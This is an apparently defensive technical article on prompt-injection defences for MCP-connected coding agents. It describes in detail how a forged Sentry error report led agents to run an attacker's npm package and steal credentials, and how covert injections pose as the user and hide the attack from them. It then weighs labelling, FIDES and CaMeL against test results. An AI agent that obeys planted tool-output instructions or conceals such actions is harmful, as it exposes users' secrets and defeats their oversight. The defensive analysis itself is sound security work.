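# Layered defences against prompt injection in tool pipelines: labelling, field stripping, deny rules, audit logs and anomaly detection

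## How instructions hidden in tool output reach an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker gives the model text that reads like an instruction, and the model follows it instead of, or in addition to, the user's request. The attack does the most harm with AI agents, because they can run commands, edit files and send messages. No single measure reliably stops prompt injection, so the people who run agents combine several. Each measure's effect depends on where it acts between the attacker's text and the damage.

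### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software that carries out the tool calls it proposes. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments, such as searching an error tracker for "unresolved". The model can only produce text, including the text of the tool call, so the surrounding software recognises the call, runs the function and adds the result, called the tool output, to the text the model reads at the next step. The model then makes another tool call or answers the user. Fixing a bug in a checkout page might take dozens of these rounds, as the agent lists the errors, opens a file, changes a line, runs the tests, reads the failures and changes another line.

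The context window contains all the text the model reads at one step: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the agent), the user's request, and tool output, which soon makes up most of the text on a long task. The software joins these into one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the model uses the whole sequence to predict what comes next.

Special tokens mark where a tool result starts and ends, and AI companies train their models to give a user's words more weight than words inside a tool result. But this learned tendency doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore instructions in the result. A program can send a database a query with placeholders and pass the user's input separately, so that the database never parses the input as a command. A language model has no such separate channel. It processes an instruction inside a tool result through the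 same computation as an instruction from the user, and whether it acts on that instruction depends on how training has taught it to respond to similar text.

### How tools connect to agents

Most agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year.

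Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a system made up of a host, its clients and the servers they connect to. The host is the application the user runs, such as the coding agent Claude Code or the editor Visual Studio Code. A server is a program that offers tools or data, either on the same machine or over the network. A client is a component of the host that connects to one server, so a host with four servers creates four clients. The overview's example of a remote server, and the one relevant here, is the server of Sentry, a widely used service that collects error reports from running software.

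In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), an exchange begins when the client asks the server which tools it has. The server returns a list with each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, the server returns a result, and the client passes the result to the model. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and doesn't require anyone to approve these steps, though it recommends that a person be able to refuse a call.

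Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host and that each server receives only the information it needs. This is good for privacy, but it means Sentry's server cannot determine whether the agent that reads its error reports can also run commands on a developer's laptop. Only the host has information about both capabilities, so the specification makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy.

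Servers must also check the inputs to their tools, control access, limit the rate of calls and "sanitize tool outputs". That phrase doesn't specify what a sanitised error report would look like, when an error message may legitimately contain almost anything. The optional metadata on a result covers its audience, priority and modification time, but not whether a stranger wrote the text.

The protocol's largest recent revision, released on 28 July 2026, removed sessions, so each request now stands alone and any copy of a server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tool's name is now in a header of the web request, so a gateway between the client and server can allow or refuse a call without parsing the body. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, returns a handle, an ordinary string that the model passes back later.

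Kale (2026), who builds agent systems on MCP, argued in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that handles now let anyone who can insert or read text in the conversation obtain a string that works like a credential. The specification's guidance partly answers this objection. It says a server that authenticates its callers should treat a handle only as a name and check the caller's rights on every call, which makes a stolen handle of little use to an outsider. Kale's objection holds for servers without authentication, where anyone who has the handle can use it. None of the announced changes marks tool results as untrusted, so a forged error report passes through the new version much as it did through the old one.

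### Indirect prompt injection

In the simplest kind of prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in data that an agent will read, so that the agent acts on them while working for somebody else. The planted text is called the payload. The attacker never has to contact the agent or its user. The attack requires a place where the attacker can write and the agent will later read, and an agent with at least one tool worth misusing.

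The first of those is less of a hurdle than it sounds, because many systems exist to take in text from strangers. Email, support tickets, public bug reports and customer records are all examples. An error tracker is another, although few developers would think of it as a way for outsiders to write to them.

### Agentjacking

*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent*, which the security company Tenet Security published on 9 June 2026, describes how a single forged error report sent through that channel led coding agents to run a stranger's code. Tenet calls the technique "agentjacking".

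The weak point is a key that Sentry makes public on purpose. When a web page crashes in a visitor's browser, the page's code sends Sentry an error report with a key, called a Data Source Name (DSN), that identifies the project the report belongs to. Because this code runs in the browser, any visitor can read the key in the page's source. Sentry documents this as safe because the key is write-only, meaning its holder can submit error reports but can't read any. That reasoning holds up fairly well as long as only people read the reports, because a forged report then does little more than waste a developer's time.

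Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, relays the steps from Tenet's report. The attacker copies the key from a website and uses it to submit a fake error. The attacker puts the payload in the error's message and in the names of its context keys, which label extra details an application records about a crash. Formatting makes the text look like part of Sentry's own page template, with what appears to be official advice on resolving the error.

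A developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved Sentry issues. The agent calls Sentry's MCP server, which returns the forged report along with the genuine ones. The agent mistakes the forged report's advice for Sentry's and follows it by running a command that downloads and runs a package the attacker has published on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code. Sentry's server supplied only text, and the harm came through a second tool, the agent's access to the command line, so inspecting either tool alone would have revealed nothing alarming.

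The command runs with the developer's own privileges. According to Tenet, it can reach environment variables, where developers commonly keep keys for Amazon's cloud and access tokens for GitHub and Sentry. It can also reach Git credentials, the addresses of private code repositories and the developer's identity. An attacker could use these to move on to the company's cloud systems or the automated pipeline that builds and ships its software.

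Somebody has authorised every step in this chain. The key is valid, the server answers a client with permission to ask, and the developer gave the agent a command line. A tool that looks for stolen passwords or known malware therefore has nothing to find until the package is already running. Tenet goes further and describes the attack as invisible to every security control, including firewalls and the monitoring software that companies install on laptops. This is an overstatement, because a prompt asking the developer to approve the command would have given a person the chance to stop it, and there would have been no cloud keys to steal if the laptop had held none.

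Muncaster reports that agents executed the payload even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. His article doesn't include the prompts or their failure rate, so it shows that such an instruction can fail but not how much it helps.

### What the figures count

Tenet published three numbers, and press coverage tended to run them together.

The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives an attack success rate of 85%, which it attributes to controlled tests on Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, three of the most popular coding agents. This rate is the share of attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. Neither The Next Web nor Muncaster gives the number of attempts or a breakdown by agent. If there were twenty attempts, 85% would be 17 of them, and the true rate could easily be 65% or 95%. The figure is good evidence that the attack often worked on the agents of mid-2026, but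 poor evidence for ranking those agents or predicting how later versions would do.

The second number, 2,388, counts organisations with a valid key that an outsider could use to submit a forged report. The count includes an organisation even if none of its agents read its Sentry reports, or if its agents have no command line to misuse.

The third and most informative number is the more than 100 agents that acted on the injected errors. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's harmless test code. Tenet reports more than 100 agents in controlled testing, with confirmed execution at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. The two sources differ on whether the figure counts agents or organisations, but on either reading the attack worked outside Tenet's own laboratory. Dividing 100 by 2,388 gives about 4%, but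 that would be a rate of compromise only if all 2,388 organisations had received a forged report and put an agent to work on it.

Tenet sells security software that works in an AI agent's runtime, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that the runtime is the only place left to catch the attack. *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) covered the company's launch eight days after the research came out. Sentry's and MCP's public documentation supports the mechanism Tenet demonstrated, but Tenet is the only source for its numbers.

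### Sentry's reply

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June. According to The Next Web, whose account follows Tenet's, Sentry acknowledged the problem, declined to fix it at the root because it was "technically not defensible", and added a filter that blocks one payload string.

Such a filter stops the exact text that Tenet used, but an attacker can get past it by rewording the payload, which takes almost no effort. Sentry's refusal is easier to defend than its filter. The key has to be public for browsers to report errors at all, and Sentry has no dependable way to tell a forged crash from a real one, because both arrive as text from an unknown machine. Still, the MCP specification calls for servers to sanitise what they return, and Sentry decides how its own server presents a stranger's words to an agent. It could, for example, avoid displaying them in a form that passes for its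 own advice, which would make the forgery less convincing but not impossible.

Support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation also carry this risk, according to The Next Web. In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported that Tenet had found a second route through Sentry. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, adopted a forged fix and passed it to a coding agent that trusted Seer. Operators who connect agents to such services cannot count on each service to clean its data, so they have to provide much of the defence themselves. SC Media's *agentjacking attack exploits ai coding tools with fake error reports* mentions agent-jackstop, a set of configurations that Tenet released for this purpose.

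### A forged record to follow

An invented case makes the defences easier to compare. Suppose an online shop uses an error tracker, and a developer there asks a coding agent to look into the unresolved errors. The agent has two tools, one that reads the tracker through MCP and one that runs commands on the developer's laptop, where a cloud key and a GitHub token are stored. Among the records that come back is this one, which an attacker has forged:

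| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| id | SHOP-4127 |
| timestamp | 14 September 2026, 08:32:10 UTC |
| level | error |
| count | 3 |
| file path | src/checkout/cart.js |
| release | 4.18.2 |
| message | A believable one-line error about an empty shopping cart, then a passage laid out as the tracker's official advice, which tells the reader to run a command that fetches the attacker's package |
| context keys | "browser", "device" and a third key whose name is a whole sentence repeating the advice |

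Most of the record looks ordinary. The file exists, the release number is current, and a count of 3 suggests a small fault that a busy developer would gladly leave to an agent. The payload is in part of the message and one key name. A person skimming the record might miss the key name, since people rarely read the labels on a list of technical details, but the model reads the whole record.

If nothing stops the attack, the agent reads the record and proposes the command as the next step of its repair, and the software runs it. The package then collects the cloud key and the token and sends them to the attacker's server. The developer may see only a line or two about a diagnostic step.

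### Where a defence can act

Defence in depth places several protective measures in an attack's path, so that an attack which gets past one still has to get past the next. It helps only to the extent that the measures fail for different reasons. A second filter that searches for the same phrase as the first adds nothing, but a text filter and a rule against unknown packages share few weaknesses. Some measures also deserve more trust than others. Pogorelec (2026), in *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, reports that the security training organisation SANS and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, regard instructions in a prompt as only suggestions. They count default-deny as the control, which means that software blocks everything nobody has expressly allowed.

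Defenders can first intervene before the model reads the forged record. The record passes from the tracker through the server and the host to the context window, and software on the server or host can label the text as untrusted, remove fields or clean them. A payload that never enters the context window cannot influence the model. However, the attacker chose the message field because it is the part of an error report that a developer most needs, and an agent that never sees it will repair fewer bugs.

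If the payload gets through, the model proposes the command as a structured request with a function name and arguments. Before the call runs, the host can compare the request with a rule or ask the developer to approve it. The forged advice can't sway this check by being persuasive, because the check covers only the command, not the model's reasons for proposing it. But developers install packages often, and a rule strict enough to catch every hostile command will also interrupt a good deal of legitimate work.

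After the call has run, a log of the agent's tool calls would show a lookup in the error tracker, immediately followed by a command that fetches a package the project has never used. The theft happens inside the package's process, so an investigator also needs operating system or network logs to see it. Detection this late does not undo the first theft, but it lets the shop revoke the cloud key and the token. The sooner the shop revokes them, the less a thief can do with them.

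## Labelling untrusted data for the model to read

The easiest defence to implement leaves the forged record in the context window and warns the model with a prompt label, a marker that shows which parts of the text are untrusted data. Software on the host or the server adds the marker to tool output, and the system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything in the marked text.

A prompt label is only text in the context window, so it cannot enforce a rule the way an access control does. An operating system refuses to open a protected file for a program without permission, whatever the program does. A label at best makes the model less likely to propose the attacker's command. If the model proposes the command anyway, the label does nothing to stop the software from running it. In Tenet's research, for example, agents ran the payload even though their prompts told them to ignore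 untrusted data.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalises this argument. It treats marking as an injective function m, meaning that m never turns two different texts into the same marked text. Suppose a model responds to each raw text x with R(x). One can then define a second model that responds to the marked text m(x) with R(x), and this definition is consistent because m is injective. So for every marker there is a possible model that obeys marked instructions exactly as another model obeys raw ones. Real models needn't behave this badly, but a marker's security depends entirely on how a particular model responds to it, which only testing can show.

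### Three forms of spotlighting

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of labelling untrusted text for a model. In each, software may change the text before the model reads it, and the system prompt describes how to recognise it.

Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text. The message field of the shop's forged record would look like this, with the words in square brackets standing in for the payload:

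```
<<Cannot read the first item of an empty cart. [forged advice from the tracker]>>
```

Datamarking weaves a marker character through the whole text, for instance in place of every space:

```
Cannot^read^the^first^item^of^an^empty^cart.^[forged^advice^from^the^tracker]
```

With delimiters, the opening symbol may be hundreds of words before the forged advice. Datamarking avoids this by keeping a marker close to every word. With either method, the label has to cover field names as well as values, because the attacker also put a sentence in the name of a context key. If the server marked only the message, that sentence would still look like part of the tracker's own structure.

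Encoding rewrites the text in a scheme such as base64, which produces an unbroken string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A capable model can decode the string as it works, and the attacker's plain English never appears in the prompt. Some schemes, such as ROT13, are a poor choice. ROT13 shifts each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. An attacker could submit a payload already in ROT13, and the defence would turn it back into English. It is much harder to write an ordinary error message that becomes readable instructions when encoded in base64.

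Encoding reduces accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse on encoded text, and Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4. A coding agent has to copy file paths and variable names exactly, so even rare decoding errors would be a nuisance.

### Why the marker has to be unpredictable

An attacker who knows that `>>` closes the untrusted text can write `>>` in the middle of the error message, and everything after it then seems to come from the operator. Hines and colleagues assume that attackers will learn the whole system prompt, and they advise against using plain delimiters in practice.

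The remedy is for software to generate a random marker for each request to the model. A marker of k characters drawn from a set of N has N^k possible values, so a blind guess succeeds with probability 1/N^k. Five characters from a set of 32 give about 33.5 million possible markers. The attacker had to submit SHOP-4127 before the developer's agent made its request, so the forged record could contain the right marker only by luck. In datamarking, if software marks only the spaces, a payload without spaces gets no marks, so Hines and colleagues suggest inserting marks at random points between tokens.

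In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much secrecy matters, although they studied forged data rather than planted instructions. Their attack added a fake button to a web page with the same identifier as a real button, so that a model would pick the wrong one. As a defence, they replaced the predictable identifiers with random six-character codes. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the attack never succeeded when the attacker made no guess at the code, and succeeded 60% to 100% of the time when the attacker guessed correctly.

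Deleting every `>>` from incoming text is a poor substitute for a random marker, because a language model may accept a slightly wrong delimiter that a conventional parser would reject. Choi and colleagues forged fields in JSON, a text format many tools use to return records. GPT-5.2 accepted the forgeries in 36% to 43% of attempts, even when they used curly quotes or dollar signs instead of the required straight quotation marks.

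### Spotlighting in tests

In the original tests, attacks rarely succeeded against datamarking or encoding. Hines and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, the newest of which was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, on 1,000 generated documents containing variations on one simple attack, which told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without any defence, the attack succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. A plain instruction to ignore embedded commands barely changed this. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the same model answered questions about the documents, 8% of attacks succeeded with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking did not measurably reduce performance on four standard language benchmarks.

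These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because the models had no tools to misuse, the attacks were all of one kind, and nobody had adapted them to get past the marking.

The marking may also not have worked for the reason its inventors intended, which was that it made the source of the text obvious to the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes Google's version, which inserted a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of an email. Google's researchers varied the parts of the defence and found that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attacker's phrases, which made the model less likely to treat them as instructions. The protection would then depend on the payload's wording and language, and the researchers expected it to be weaker in some languages.

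Tests on agents with tools often use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated banking, travel and office tasks while some tool outputs contain planted instructions. According to *RAISED* (2026), the benchmark's delimiting defence wraps every tool response in « and » and adds an explanation to the system prompt. *AgentShield* (2026) tested AgentDojo's built-in spotlighting on four models, with 512 runs per model with the defence and 512 without. The attack success rate fell on only one model, Llama 3.3. It stayed the same on DeepSeek-V3 and rose by 3.3 percentage points on GPT-4o-mini.

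Hines and colleagues advised against fixed delimiters, so poor results with them are weak evidence about how well datamarking or random markers work. But fixed delimiters are the easiest form of labelling to add, and probably the one most operators would try first.

### Reminders and training

Another simple measure is to repeat the user's task after each tool output. In the version *RAISED* describes, the host adds this reminder as a message in the user's name. A copy of the developer's request would then follow the forged record, so the payload would no longer be the last thing the model reads before its next step.

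The amount of added text grows with the length of the request and the number of rounds. Repeating a 20-word request forty times adds 800 words to the context window, but a 2,000-word specification would add 80,000. *PARSE* (2026) points out that the method still relies on the model to attribute the planted instruction to the retrieved text. A reminder also does little against a payload that looks like part of the task. For example, the request "Look into the unresolved errors" does not conflict with planted advice presented as a fix for one of them.

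Models learn to give a user's words more weight than a tool result through training based on a ranking of sources, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy. The system prompt usually ranks first, then the user, then tool output. Training rewards the model for following the higher-ranked source when two of them conflict. A label tells the model which source a piece of text came from, and this training makes the model more likely to act on that information.

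The ranking has two weak points. The model can rank text only by where it appears to come from, so a payload that passes for a user message gets the user's rank. Also, as Choi and colleagues note, current training of this kind teaches models to separate instructions from data but not to distinguish between kinds of data. A tracker's own fields and a stranger's error message both arrive as tool output, so they get the same rank.

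### The covert-injection study

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) presents an attack that poses as the user. The planted text opens as a follow-up message from the user, which makes the agent more likely to obey. It then states the attacker's task and directs the agent back to what it was doing, so the user is less likely to notice.

The ending works because agents of this type tend to write their final reply about whatever they did last. Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks of older kinds, using GPT-4o to judge whether each final reply revealed the attack and comparing its judgements with human labels. In 71% of the revealed attacks, the agent had finished with the attacker's task. In 68% of the unrevealed attacks, which they call covert, the agent had returned to the user's task before replying. In the shop's case, a covert success would mean that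 the developer reads a normal report about a repaired shopping cart.

They ran the attack on AgentDojo with 949 pairs of a user task and an attacker's task. The defences included a fixed pair of delimiters, a "prevention prompt" that told the agent to ignore instructions in tool output, and repetition of the user's task. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, with covert successes in parentheses.

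| Model | No defence | Delimiters | Prevention prompt | Task repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4 (36.0) | 56.3 (36.6) | 56.9 (21.0) | 41.3 (33.5) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5 (23.8) | 37.1 (26.8) | 31.6 (21.5) | 16.9 (11.9) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38.5 (17.9) | 36.3 (15.4) | 32.2 (15.6) | 18.2 (15.6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.8 (38.5) | 47.8 (40.2) | 31.0 (26.3) | 35.6 (31.1) |

The delimiters did not change the average over the four models, which was 44% with or without them. The prevention prompt made a large difference only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, although on Qwen3-235B it made more of the successful attacks visible to the user.

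Task repetition did best, cutting the success rate by 12 to 20 points, but it was less effective against covert attacks. On GPT-4o-mini, successful attacks that a user could have noticed fell from 20.6% of all attempts to 2.6%, while covert ones fell only from 17.9% to 15.6%. Qwen3-235B shows a similar pattern. A likely reason is that the reminder sends the agent back to the user's task before it replies, which helps conceal the attack.

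All four models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the absolute rates don't carry over to current agents. The rates also depend heavily on the attack. When the researchers planted the attacker's task as a bare to-do item, the attack succeeded less than 4% of the time on every model, even without a defence. An operator who tested a label only against that attack would have wrongly concluded that prompt injection was hardly a problem.

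### Labels in deployed MCP servers

Supabase, a company that hosts databases, uses prompt labels in its MCP server, which wraps query results in instructions that discourage the model from following commands in the data. Supabase describes this as "not foolproof" in its documentation and advises users to review the output before going further. According to PolicyLayer's *execute_sql*, a page in a catalogue of MCP tools, the query tool's description carries a similar warning, which the model reads before making any call.

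In 2025, the company General Analysis showed that text planted in a database could lead a developer's agent using the server to copy private data into a field the attacker could read. *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (Supabase, 2025) reports that Supabase's engineers tested the warnings on weaker models, which are more vulnerable to such attacks, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. Supabase concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", and it now advises developers never to connect agents directly to production data. It gives no attack success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how large the reduction was.

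A warning inside a tool result arrives through the same channel as the payload, so a model that has learned to discount instructions in tool output may discount the warning too. A warning in the system prompt avoids this problem, but the host writes that prompt, and a server's developer usually has no control over it.

The security company Arcjet labels the structure of its results instead. Its MCP server returns details of web requests, including paths and headers that attackers can write. Arcjet's *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection* gives the rule its developers follow: "trusted guidance must never contain untrusted text." Software composes the trusted fields from fixed templates, counters and a limited set of values, and everything else goes under a heading called `untrustedData`. An error tracker that followed the rule might return the forged record like this:

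```
{
  "id": "SHOP-4127",
  "summary": "Unresolved error, received 3 times.",
  "untrustedData": {
    "message": "…",
    "contextKeys": ["browser", "device", "…"],
    "filePath": "src/checkout/cart.js",
    "release": "4.18.2"
  }
}
```

The file path and release number belong under the untrusted heading, even though they look harmless, because the attacker supplied them along with everything else in the report. The tracker itself assigned the identifier and counted the reports, so those two fields can stay outside that heading.

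Arcjet's developers also run automated tests that plant hostile strings in many kinds of input and check that none reaches a trusted field. This is an advantage over a warning in prose, because the tests can show that the server applies the label correctly every time, though not that a model will respect it. Arcjet gives no attack success rates.

### Data that legitimately contains instructions

"Never obey instructions in tool output" is the wrong rule for a coding agent, because many ordinary tasks depend on such instructions. For example, a README file explains how to build a project, and a runbook lists the steps for engineers to take when a service fails.

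In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell useful instructions from irrelevant ones. They took 89 command-line tasks, removed a necessary piece of information from each request, and put it in a file or other material that the agent would probably read while working. Next to this cue they put a distractor, a plausible instruction unrelated to the task. In a database recovery task, for example, the cue gave the expected number of records and the problem with the log, while the distractor was an instruction to save the operating system's kernel version to a file.

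Each agent gets a cue utilisation U, the share of tasks it completes after reading the cue, counting only tasks it could solve with the full request. It also gets a distraction resistance R, the share of distractors it reads and doesn't act on. The overall score, task alignment, is T = U × R, so an agent that obeys everything or ignores everything scores close to zero.

GPT-5.5 used the most cues (85%) but resisted only 27% of distractors, for a score of 23%. Claude Opus 4.7 used 77% of cues and resisted 94% of distractors, for a score of 72%. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted only 12% of distractors. All the models ran in the same surrounding software with no added defence, so the differences come from the models, presumably in large part from their training. The 82-point gap in resistance between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is far larger than any effect of the labels in Lee and colleagues'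 study.

Mavali and colleagues then tested six defences on three of the models. All six reduced both the number of distractors that agents followed and the number of tasks they completed. Agents completed more tasks with spotlighting, which used fresh random markers for each trial, or with reminders of the task than with filters that delete suspicious text, but they also followed more distractors. The distractors were harmless, so an agent that saves an unrequested file might still refuse to install an unknown package.

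Two of their smaller experiments are relevant to the forged error report. In the first, a useful cue beside the distractor made the agent 9 to 19 points more likely to follow the distractor on the two models they tried. In the second, one model, MiniMax-M2.7, resisted 88% of distractors unrelated to its task but only 50% of those written to fit it. The forged report has both advantages, because it contains a believable error in a real file and its advice concerns the problem the developer asked about.

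It would be better for an operator to label data according to who can write to it. A runbook that only the shop's own engineers can edit may not need a label, but an error message that any visitor can submit always needs one. The operator could instead soften the label and tell the model to use the data wherever it serves the user's request, but the model would then have to judge relevance, and the forged advice is written to seem relevant.

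### Payloads that imitate the tool's own guidance

Spotlighting separates the operator's text from the document, but it marks the genuine and forged parts of the document in the same way. *PARSE* finds that it therefore gives the model no signal when a payload resembles the content around it, as Tenet's payload did by copying the look of Sentry's page template.

Arcjet's layout partly solves this problem, because real guidance has a fixed place and forged guidance appears elsewhere. But an attacker can try to forge the layout too. Choi and colleagues planted text in one JSON field that looked like the end of that field and the start of a new record. A conventional parser would have treated the text as part of the field, but the six models returned the attacker's data in 31% to 43% of attempts. In a demonstration on GitHub, the researchers posted a comment that seemed to contain a second comment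 from the project's maintainer, recommending a command. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all treated the second comment as real. Each agent asked the user before running the command, but described it as a fix from the maintainer, which would reassure most people.

Random markers also help with JSON. When software added a random suffix to every genuine field name and the prompt told the model to trust only fields with that suffix, the attack success rate dropped to 3% or less. It stayed there even when the attacker guessed the suffix, so secrecy can't have been the main reason the markers worked on JSON. The suffixes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on ordinary questions from 81% to 74%, but hardly changed the accuracy of the OpenAI and Gemini models.

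### Labels lost in summaries

On a long task, the host may have the model summarise older parts of the context window to save space. Datamarked text, which has a marker beside every word, can lose its markers in the summary. It might become, for example, a plain note that the tracker recommends installing a certain package. The model then reads this note as part of its own earlier work, with no sign that the text came from a stranger.

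The same loss can occur when one agent reports to another, as it did when Sentry's agent Seer passed on a forged fix. Choi and colleagues describe a related weakness in systems that split the work between two models. One model reads untrusted data but cannot call tools, and the other calls tools but sees only the first model's results. Planted instructions never reach the second model directly, but a forged value can pass through the first model's summary into a tool call.

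The host can restore the label by marking any summary as untrusted if the model read untrusted text while writing it. To do that, the host has to keep its own record of where each piece of text came from, because the model's prose doesn't reliably show this. However, after forty rounds of reading error reports, web pages and other people's code, nearly all of the agent's notes would carry the label, and the model could no longer use it to tell which notes to doubt.

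## Labels that software enforces

An integrity label is a trusted or untrusted tag that software attaches to data and enforces outside the model. The host keeps the tag in its own memory beside the data and checks it before running a tool call. The check does not depend on the model following the tag or even receiving it. If the forged error report leads the shop's agent to propose the attacker's command, the host will still refuse to run it.

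The host marks every record from the tracker as untrusted because the label depends on who could have written the data. The host therefore doesn't need to distinguish forged reports from genuine ones.

### How labels spread

Computer scientists have studied such labels since the 1970s under the name information-flow control. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues adapted the method to AI agents in a system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

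The simplest version has two levels, with trusted ranked below untrusted. An operation called the join, written ⊔, returns the higher of two labels:

```
trusted   ⊔ trusted   = trusted
trusted   ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
untrusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
```

If software computes a value z from x and y, then label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), so a single untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Security engineers call this taint propagation. It is hard to apply to a language model because nobody can say exactly which words in the context window led to a particular tool call. FIDES conservatively labels the model's output with the join (⊔) of the labels on everything the model read.

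A policy then sets the highest label each tool will accept, both for the context that produced the call and for each argument. Suppose the shop's policy is "no shell command while the context is untrusted". The attack now runs as follows:

1. The system prompt and the developer's request are trusted, so the context window starts out trusted.
2. The model asks for the unresolved errors. Reading the tracker changes nothing, so the policy allows this call in any context.
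3. The host labels the returned records untrusted and adds them to the context window, which becomes untrusted as a whole.
4. The model reads the forged advice and proposes the command. The proposal inherits the untrusted label.
5. The host compares that label with the policy and blocks the call, so the attacker's package never reaches the laptop.

Rewording the payload would not help the attacker, because the host doesn't examine the wording at all.

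Confidentiality labels work the same way for secrets. With two levels, public and secret, anything computed from secret data becomes secret. A finer version labels each piece of data with a list of permitted readers, and the join of two labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both. The host can refuse to send the summary to anyone else.

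This would not have protected the shop's cloud key, because the attacker's package steals the key without making another tool call that the host could check. For an agent with a command line, the integrity policy has to block the command before it runs.

### Over-tainting and its remedies

After step 5 the context window is still untrusted. To finish repairing the developer's shopping cart, the agent needs to run the tests, but that is also a shell command, so the host blocks it. Because the agent read one record from a stranger, it can't run shell commands for the rest of the task, and a harmless record would have had the same effect. This problem is called over-tainting, and it makes the simple version of the policy nearly useless for a coding agent.

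FIDES reduces the problem by keeping untrusted values out of the context window. The host stores them in variables and gives the main model only their names:

```
{
  "id": "SHOP-4127",
  "count": 3,
  "message": #var1,
  "contextKeys": #var2,
  "filePath": #var3
}
```

The main model can pass `#var1` to a tool, for instance to copy the message into a ticket, and the host fills in the contents when the call runs. FIDES hides a value only if reading it would raise the label of the context, so the model can still read the trusted fields.

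But an agent that fixes bugs has to learn something about the bug. FIDES therefore has a second model, without tools, which reads a variable and answers a question about it. The main model can require the answer to be yes or no, or one option from a list. The software enforces that form by restricting which tokens the second model can generate.

Costa and colleagues rank these forms by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries one bit, and a choice among 200 files carries at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. Neither is enough to hold a paragraph of fake advice, so a policy may accept such an answer even though it came from untrusted text. The shop's agent could list the project's own source files, ask which one the error concerns, and get back `src/checkout/cart.js`. It could then open the file and run the tests in a trusted context, but it would know less about the fault than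 a developer who had read the message.

If that isn't enough, the agent can open the variable and read everything. The context is then untrusted from that point on.

### FIDES in tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 user tasks of AgentDojo, using an attack that assumes knowledge of the agent's tools. On GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent. With FIDES running but its policy checks off, 21 succeeded, because nothing stopped the agent from opening a variable and acting on its contents. None succeeded with the checks on.

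That zero is less surprising given how the data was labelled. AgentDojo comes without labels, so the researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks uses. The experiment therefore tests enforcement under ideal labelling, whereas an operator has to label data without knowing which attacks will come.

The drop in completed tasks is more informative. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents using OpenAI's o1 completed when not under attack.

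| Tasks | No policy | Policy, nothing hidden | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 70.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 82.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 96.2 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 87.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

The middle column shows the effect of over-tainting, which is most severe on the Slack tasks. FIDES recovers about 16 percentage points on average but remains about 23 points below the unprotected agent. Travel is the exception because the policy lets many travel tools run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks. The basic agent could already use them freely, so hiding data only hindered the work.

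Some of the drop in task completion occurs because models handle variables clumsily. With the policy checks off, FIDES's completion rate was 23.7 percentage points below the basic agent's on GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points below on o1. Both models are old, and later ones have probably narrowed the gap further.

A better model can't remove the rest. In more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the right action depends on what the data says. For example, a user may ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the policy exists to prevent. "Look into the unresolved errors" is another such request, and attackers exploit this kind most easily. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that a standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, and at most 63.9% when the request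 was more precise.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, separates planning from data more strictly. The main model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs it. The main model never reads what the tools return.

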